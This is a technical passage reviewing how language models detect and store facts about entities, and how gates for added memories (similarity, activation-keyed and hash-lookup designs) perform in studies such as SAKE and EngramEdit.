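The author found that neuron 2946 in the first layer tends to activate on two-token names such as "Harry Potter". An attention head in the same layer helps it. When the two tokens form a familiar name, the head attends strongly from the second token to the first. Otherwise, it spreads its attention over about five preceding tokens.

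GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, which form about 2.5 billion ordered pairs. The author first kept the pairs whose attention score in this head was far above average, which left about a million. The author then calculated how strongly each remaining pair would activate the neuron and discarded those below a threshold. Both steps use the model's weights directly, so the author did not have to run the full model on billions of inputs.

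The author's impression was that at least half of the resulting pairs were real. The published list includes Elizabeth Warren, San Diego and Tony Blair, as well as ordinary phrases such as "ice cream" and "mutual fund". It also includes "Capitol dioxide", "Marshall Kong" and nine pairs that begin with "Serge", from "Serge Johnson" to "Serge sheets". Some entries appear to be parts of longer names, such as "Call Duty" from the game Call of Duty.

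This is an impressive result for a neuron that the author reports finding with fewer than five examples. If 100,000 of the 2.5 billion pairs are real names or phrases, a random pair has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being real, and the filter raised that chance to about 1 in 2. But almost all the rejected pairs are nonsense, so they are easy to reject. The mistakes are concentrated among plausible names. The author reports that a famous surname typically produces about five pairs with different first names, and suggests that the first layer can't distinguish them.

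The list is also weaker evidence about stored facts than it may seem, because the author judged whether each name was real, not whether GPT-2 could answer a question about the person. Even whether a name is real can be hard to judge by appearance. "Luther Strange" looks like one of the false combinations but was a US senator. To test storage, researchers would have to ask the model about the listed people and about real people whom the filter rejected.

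The method would be hard to extend to the goalkeeper because three tokens already allow 127 trillion possible names, and many Polish names are longer than that. The author suggests that a circuit for longer names might allow a shortcut, but hasn't found one. A reader asked whether a simpler method, such as choosing a first token and letting the model predict the next, would produce a list of similar quality, but the post doesn't include that comparison.

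### Reading a fact out of the activations

Researchers could also skip the yes-or-no decision and try to decode the fact itself. Merullo and colleagues studied linear formulas that turn a subject's activations into an answer's activations. Researchers could fit such a formula to stored goalkeepers and their birthplaces, apply it to a held-out goalkeeper, and pick the town whose activations are closest to the result.

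However, some town is always closest, so the method would return a birthplace even for the invented Roman Lewandowicz. The researcher would need an independent record to reject that answer. If such a record gives a real person's birthplace, decoding adds little to what people already know about him, though it can still show what the model stores.

The formula could also have a high success rate because some answers are common. If 60% of the goalkeepers were born in Warsaw, guessing Warsaw for everyone would be right 60% of the time. The formula would have to beat that rate, and it should do worse when the researcher gives it another goalkeeper's activations. Without these comparisons, the researcher can't rule out that the formula reflects only where goalkeepers tend to be born.

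### Why a gate might fail on a new entity

If a gate works on its tuning examples but fails on held-out goalkeepers in ordinary sentences, the failure could have several causes, and each needs a different experiment to test it.

The tokenizer may split the name into several tokens, none of which identifies the person on its own. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' probes found no signal until after the first tokens of an alias. They were also less accurate for five-token phrases than for three-token strings, but the phrases came with much more varied training sentences, so name length may not be the cause. An experiment could randomly give single-token names to half of the invented goalkeepers and four-token names to the rest, then use the same sentences for both groups. If the gate failed only on the longer names, tokenization would be the likely cause.

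GPT-2's tokenizer also usually tokenizes a name differently at the start of a text than after a space. In Gao and colleagues' study, the entity's name began every training sentence but came later in every question, so the memory may have looked up different entries for the name itself.

The gate may also read activations at the wrong position. Krasheninnikov and colleagues kept the name and the end of the question at fixed positions, and their probes did best at the last token of each. An ordinary sentence can continue for ten words after the name, and by its end the activations may mostly reflect something else. Recording activations at the end of the name and at the end of the sentence, for every test sentence, would test this. If a gate separated the goalkeepers at the first position but not the second, the problem would be the reading position.

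Another possibility is that the gate learned a template during tuning instead of anything about the entities. Brzezinka's transfer tests showed some sign of this when the wording changed. Researchers can check by swapping a stored goalkeeper for an unstored one in the same sentence, then keeping the goalkeeper and changing the sentence. The look-up gate based on Gao and colleagues' memory would respond only to the change in sentence form. Tuning a gate with this problem on many different wordings might help.

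These checks can share one set of goalkeepers. Two name lengths, two reading positions and two sets of wordings give eight AUROCs to compare. The 200 test goalkeepers in the earlier example would be too few, because each name length would have only 50 stored and 50 unstored people, and a useless gate could then get an AUROC from about 0.39 to 0.61 by chance.

The gate may also be right even though the model fails to recall the fact. Calderon and colleagues found such recall failures to be common even in the strongest models they tested. To test for this, researchers could give the model a passage from the goalkeeper's biography that stops just before his birthplace or, as Jang and colleagues did, insert a retrieval state taken from a different fact. If either method restored correct answers for stored goalkeepers but not for unstored ones, the facts would already have been in the weights,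 and the failure would be in recall rather than in the gate.

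## Membership in an added memory

A developer who attaches a memory to a model chooses which records to store there, so they can count how often a gate misses a stored record and how often it opens without one. Any gate for facts the model learned in pretraining is hard to score because nobody has a list of those facts.

Such gates come in two main designs. A similarity gate turns the current prompt into a vector and opens if that vector is close enough to a stored key. A lookup gate opens if the prompt contains a particular sequence of words.

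### Similarity to a stored key

Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, use a similarity gate to overwrite facts, for example to make a model name a footballer's new club. Each edit works as follows:

1. A language model writes about 100 paraphrases of the sentence that should get a new ending, such as "He plays for".
2. The system represents each paraphrase as a vector and finds the center $c$ of these vectors.
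3. It runs the model on the paraphrases alone, then again with an instruction that forces the new answer. It fits a linear formula that turns the first set of final-layer activations into the second.
4. When a user's prompt $x$ arrives, the system applies the formula only if the prompt's vector $h(x)$ lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the center:

$$\lVert h(x) - c \rVert < \varepsilon$$

The vectors in step 2 could be the model's own activations, but the reported experiments used embeddings of the prompt, which are numerical summaries of its text. SAKE's results are therefore only indirect evidence about activation-based gates.

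Suppose four paraphrases lie at distances 2, 4, 6 and 8 from the center, and four questions about other footballers lie at 5, 7, 9 and 11. With a threshold of $\varepsilon = 6.5$, the gate opens for three of the paraphrases and wrongly opens for one of the other questions. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 8.5 opens it for the last paraphrase, but also for a second wrong question. Scialanga and colleagues varied the threshold over 150 edits from CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts such as a wrong mother tongue for a real person. A larger $\varepsilon$ made the edits work on more paraphrases but also disturbed more of the other answers.

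They then fixed the threshold and tested 2,000 edits. GPT2-XL gave the new answer for 85% of paraphrases, and Llama 2 7B did so for 82%. The models kept their original behaviour on 85% and 86%, respectively, of the prompts that an edit should not affect. These prompts are same-domain negatives because they change only the subject and keep the relation and the old answer.

The scores were much lower when the subject stayed the same and the relation changed. On another set of edits, GPT2-XL kept its original answer to only 58% of such questions, and Llama 2 to 57%. Scialanga and colleagues attribute some of the low scores on this set to inconsistencies in the data. If the gate opens when someone asks where the footballer was born, it correctly indicates that the memory holds a record about him. But the record concerns his club, so the system may change an answer it should have left alone.

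### A gate keyed to the topic

*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* describes a gate that does read activations. The memory stores a user's statements, such as "My dog's name is Pepper", for use in later conversations. To write a record, the system runs some ordinary follow-up messages through the model, with and without the statement before them, and stores the difference in activations.

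The key comes only from the run without the statement, so it describes the topic of the follow-up messages and contains nothing about Pepper. Before averaging the activations into a key, the system whitens them, rescaling them so that patterns common to all text don't dominate the comparison. Without this step, keys for unrelated situations looked almost as similar as keys for related ones.

In a later conversation, the system computes a vector $q$ from the user's text in the same way. The gate opens if

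$$\max_j \cos(q, k_j) > \theta$$

where $k_j$ are the record's keys, one for each follow-up message, and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The threshold $\theta$ is the value that 95% of a set of generic prompts fall below.

With this gate, about 98% of the replies to 50 unrelated prompts were token-for-token identical to those of the model without a memory. When the gate was forced open, only 6% and 10% were identical in the two Qwen models tested. The gate does keep the memory out of unrelated conversations, but the calibration nearly guarantees this, because it sets the threshold so that only about 5% of generic prompts exceed it. The opening rates given earlier, 3.5% and 4.0%, are close to that target.

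The study reports no same-domain negatives, although its 12 facts include the names of the user's dog, cat, sister and brother. The author could have checked whether the gate for the dog's name opens when the user asks about the cat. It might well open, because the key describes a topic, and the 98% figure wouldn't show it.

A gate that compares raw hidden states may fail to tell similar entities apart. In *Prometheus Mind*, Wind (2026) compared Qwen3-4B's hidden states for single words and found a cosine similarity of 0.98 between "Paris" and "London" and 0.99 between "wife" and "brother". A gate with a threshold of 0.95 on these vectors would accept London as a match for Paris. Wind also found that three directions accounted for 86% of the variation among words for relations, so the difference between "wife" and "brother" makes up only a small part of the vector.

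The hidden states still contain the information that distinguishes one word from another. Wind trained a projection, a small network that transforms these states, to amplify the differences, and the average similarity between distinct words fell from 0.98 to 0.09. Whitening has a similar purpose. Neither study tested whether its correction would separate two obscure goalkeepers, whose vectors may be even more alike than those of two famous capitals.

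### Checking for an occupied row

A lookup gate does not need a similarity threshold. *When to Adapt* (Hou and Wang, 2026) uses one in its Engram Adapter, a memory that specializes a frozen model in a domain such as news or medicine. The memory consists of tables with 90,007 rows each. For every sequence of two or three tokens, a hash function (a fixed arithmetic rule) converts the token numbers into a row number in each of four tables. When a sequence occurs in the training text, the system permanently flags its four rows as occupied. Later, the model can use the memory for a sequence only if all four of the sequence's rows are flagged.

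The alternative would be to train a gate to predict from hidden states whether a prompt belongs to the domain. Hou and Wang argue that a small training set is often not enough for such a gate to learn a reliable boundary. The gate can also wrongly accept or reject a prompt, whereas an occupancy flag records that a row was used in training, so the rows for any exact sequence that occurred in training are certainly flagged. Treating rows with values close to zero as empty, instead of using flags, would miss sequences whose learned values happened to be small.

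However, a flag for "goalkeeper Kowalski" establishes only that the training text contained those two words in that order. It doesn't record any fact about him. Hou and Wang don't test the Engram Adapter on entities because its purpose is to recognize domains.

The flags can also be wrong in the other direction, because different sequences may share a row. Hou and Wang estimate how often this would happen if training filled 10,000 rows in each table and the four row numbers were independent. A new sequence would then find four occupied rows with a probability of

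$$\left(\frac{10{,}000}{90{,}007}\right)^4 \approx 0.00015$$

or 0.015%. But in the hash formula they print, the four row numbers of a sequence differ only by fixed offsets. Two sequences that share a row in one table therefore share a row in all four, and the extra tables provide no protection. By that formula, the probability is about 11%.

Hou and Wang say that the independence assumption fails in practice. When they ran the news memory on medical exam questions and the medical memory on news, all the rows looked up were occupied at 26 to 28% of token positions. Some of these matches presumably come from ordinary phrases that occur in both kinds of text.

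The openings did little harm to accuracy on the medical questions, which was 53.60% with the news memory attached and 53.65% without it. This is mostly because the vector the memory added was small, on average less than 0.1% of the length of the residual stream vector. Removing the occupancy check lowered average accuracy on 12 legal tasks only from 72.5% to 72.1%, and the model without any memory scored 71.9%. Stable accuracy on other tasks is therefore poor evidence that a gate distinguished those tasks from the memory's own subject.

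Prompt format may also affect which rows match. Hou and Wang ended every news prompt with the same instruction to choose the article's category. Once training had flagged the phrases in that instruction, they would match at the end of any news prompt, whatever the article was about. The memory Gao and colleagues studied had the same weakness.

### Exact words and different entities

*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ties the lookup to the subject's name, which makes the lookup much closer to a gate for entities. It edits LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with 68.5 billion parameters, almost half of them in a built-in table of vectors for short token sequences. To change a fact, it adjusts the vectors for the two-, three- and four-token sequences that end at the last token of the subject's name. It does this for the original sentence and for four rewordings, since different wordings put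 different tokens before the name.

Cai and colleagues store each adjustment under its exact token sequence, which rules out hash collisions between edits. Any remaining confusion between two entities must come from words they share.

After 2,000 CounterFact edits, which adjusted 9,253 entries, Cai and colleagues tested the model on 4,000 new paraphrases and 20,000 neighbouring prompts about other subjects. They recorded whether each prompt activated any adjusted entry. They counted an edit as successful on a paraphrase if the model scored the new answer above the original one.

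The lookup found the right record for 98% of the paraphrases, and the edit succeeded on at least 97% of those. The other 2%, about 78 prompts, accounted for half of all the failures. The lookup misses when a paraphrase activates none of the right entries, and Cai and colleagues used the rewordings to prevent this. Edits succeeded on 97% of paraphrases with the rewordings and 75% without them.

Editing should not change the model's answers to the neighbouring prompts. Before editing, the model preferred the original answer on 17,534 of them. After editing, it got 567 of these wrong. Of those 567 prompts, 92% activated at least one adjusted entry, and 80% activated adjusted entries belonging only to other edits.

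The overall error rate was 3.2%, but the rate was much higher for prompts that activated an adjusted entry. Only 44 of the prompts that activated none went wrong, or 0.28%, which implies that there were about 15,700 of them. That leaves roughly 1,800 prompts that did activate an adjusted entry, of which 523, or nearly 30%, went wrong.

As a rough estimate from the same figures, the lookup, treated as a gate, opens for at least 98% of prompts about edited facts and about 10% of these neighbours. A gate that detected only the domain would open for nearly all prompts in both groups. Some of the 10% may not be errors in detecting entities, because a neighbouring subject could also be the subject of another edit.

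Exact lookup confuses entities because it matches words rather than the things they refer to. If each word is one token, an edit about the University of Warsaw adjusts the entry for "of Warsaw", and a question about the Museum of Warsaw activates the same entry. An edit about Jan Kowalski the goalkeeper adjusts the entry for "Jan Kowalski", which is also active for the politician of the same name.

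Longer sequences separate entities better, but they miss more paraphrases. The table shows the percentage of prompts that had the intended outcome when Cai and colleagues adjusted only certain lengths.

| Sequence lengths adjusted | Edited sentences | New paraphrases | Neighbouring prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| 1 to 4 tokens | 99.0 | 96.0 | 74.6 |
| 2 tokens only | 98.3 | 96.4 | 84.5 |
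| 2 to 4 tokens | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |
| 4 tokens only | 68.9 | 57.8 | 87.4 |

Sequence length plays much the same role here as $\varepsilon$ in SAKE. The unedited model already fails on 13% of the neighbouring prompts, so SAKE's gate may not cause all of its 15% either, although the models differ.

Edits can also interfere with each other. After 5,000 CounterFact edits, only 433 of the facts shared an adjusted entry with another fact, but these included 48 of the 49 edits that failed on their own sentence. If two edits require different changes to the same entry, such as the one for "of Warsaw", they can't both be made exactly. Overlap would presumably be more common in a memory for one country's footballers, many of whom share surnames.

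### When the right record does not produce the right answer

A user may get a wrong answer even if the gate opens correctly. In *What Survives*, two models had to use stored facts to fulfill requests such as writing a birthday message to the user's sister. The smaller model did so cleanly in at most 15% of replies, and the larger one in at most 12%. With the fact in the prompt, they succeeded in 96% and 98%.

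The gate was not the main problem. At double the memory strength, 89% and 86% of replies mentioned the fact without using it properly, mostly in loops such as "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". The system opens or closes the gate before it adds anything to the activations, so the strength can't affect the gate, which must have been open for most of these requests at the lower strength too.

The author's explanation is that a model reading a fact in its prompt can use attention to retrieve the information relevant to each question, whereas the memory adds a fixed average of the fact's effect throughout the reply. For a dog's name, that average does little more than make the model more likely to produce the word "Pepper". The memory also never helped the models answer yes-or-no questions such as "Is my dog called Pepper?"

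The memory could even reverse a stored preference. To store "I can't stand jazz music", one version subtracted the average activations for similar statements about rock, classical music and other genres. That removed the dislike, which all the statements shared, and left mainly jazz. When the user later asked for music to cook to, the larger model recommended Miles Davis. Subtracting instead the activations for "I'm a huge jazz fan" preserved the dislike.

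Scialanga and colleagues separate detection from use more cleanly, because they tried two ways of changing the activations behind the same gate. In GPT2-XL, edits worked on 35% of paraphrases with the simpler method, which added a fixed vector, and on 85% with the fitted formula. The gate had evidently opened for most of the paraphrases, though the first result alone would have suggested that it missed almost two thirds of them.

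Wind reports a more extreme case. *Prometheus Mind* retrieves an answer from a structured memory, then converts it into a vector that makes the frozen model output that answer. A small network trained for this conversion worked for all 68 training facts but none of 8 held-out facts. Wind replaced the network with rows of the model's output matrix, which need no training because each row already corresponds to one vocabulary token. This version produced 7 of the 8 held-out answers.

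Retrieval had therefore presumably found the right record for at least seven of the facts, and the failure was in the injection. With only eight facts, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%, but the contrast with the second version is still hard to attribute to chance.

*Prometheus Mind* also weakens the assumption that the designer knows what the memory contains, because the system writes its own records from what the user says. On a benchmark of 132 cases, it got the entity right for 82% of the facts but the relation for only 47%, although its relation classifier had scored 100% on its own examples. It recorded the whole fact correctly 37% of the time. If a user mentions that her husband Mark is a doctor, the memory may instead contain a different fact about Mark. Anyone who scores a gate on such a system should compare its decisions with the records the system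 wrote, not with the facts the user stated.

### What a record implies about the base model

Suppose a developer adds a record of an obscure goalkeeper's birthplace to the memory. If the gate then opens for him but not for other goalkeepers, and the model names the right town, that is excellent evidence that the memory has a record about him, but by itself it doesn't show what the base model stores.

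Cai and colleagues showed that their model's new answers depended on entries in the added memory by disabling those entries. Each fact depended on fewer than five entries on average. Disabling a fact's own entries made the model fail on 5,228 of the 5,850 prompts it had got right, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen entries made it fail on none.

When a fact's entries were disabled, the model also went back to preferring the original answer on average. This is some evidence that the unedited model stored something about these subjects, but it comes from disabling the entries. Most of the entries contradicted what the model had learned before, so treating them as a sample of its knowledge would have given the wrong answer for nearly every fact.

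A record in the added memory can be evidence for or against the base model knowing an entity, depending on how the developer chose which entities to add, even if the gate works identically in each case. In a hypothetical example, the base model knows 300 of 1,000 footballers. One developer tests the model and adds records for the 700 players it doesn't know, plus 30 whom the test misjudged. The base model knows only 30 of these 730 players, about 4%, so having a record is evidence against prior knowledge. Another developer copies records for the 200 most famous players from an encyclopedia. The base model knows 180 of them, so a player with a record has a 90% chance of being known.

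The simplest way to find out what knowledge the base model stores is to test it with the memory switched off. This is easy when the memory is a separate module, as in *Prometheus Mind*, where removing the added parts restores the original model exactly.

An added memory can also affect probes, depending on where it enters the model. The memory in *What Survives* acts only in the last few layers, so a familiarity probe in the middle of the model would give the same reading with or without it. In LongCat-Flash-Lite, the looked-up vectors join the token's own vector before the first layer, so every later activation can reflect an added entry. A probe that labels the goalkeeper "known" might then be responding to an entry that a developer recently added. An auditor studying the base model should therefore take the probe's reading with the added entries disabled.
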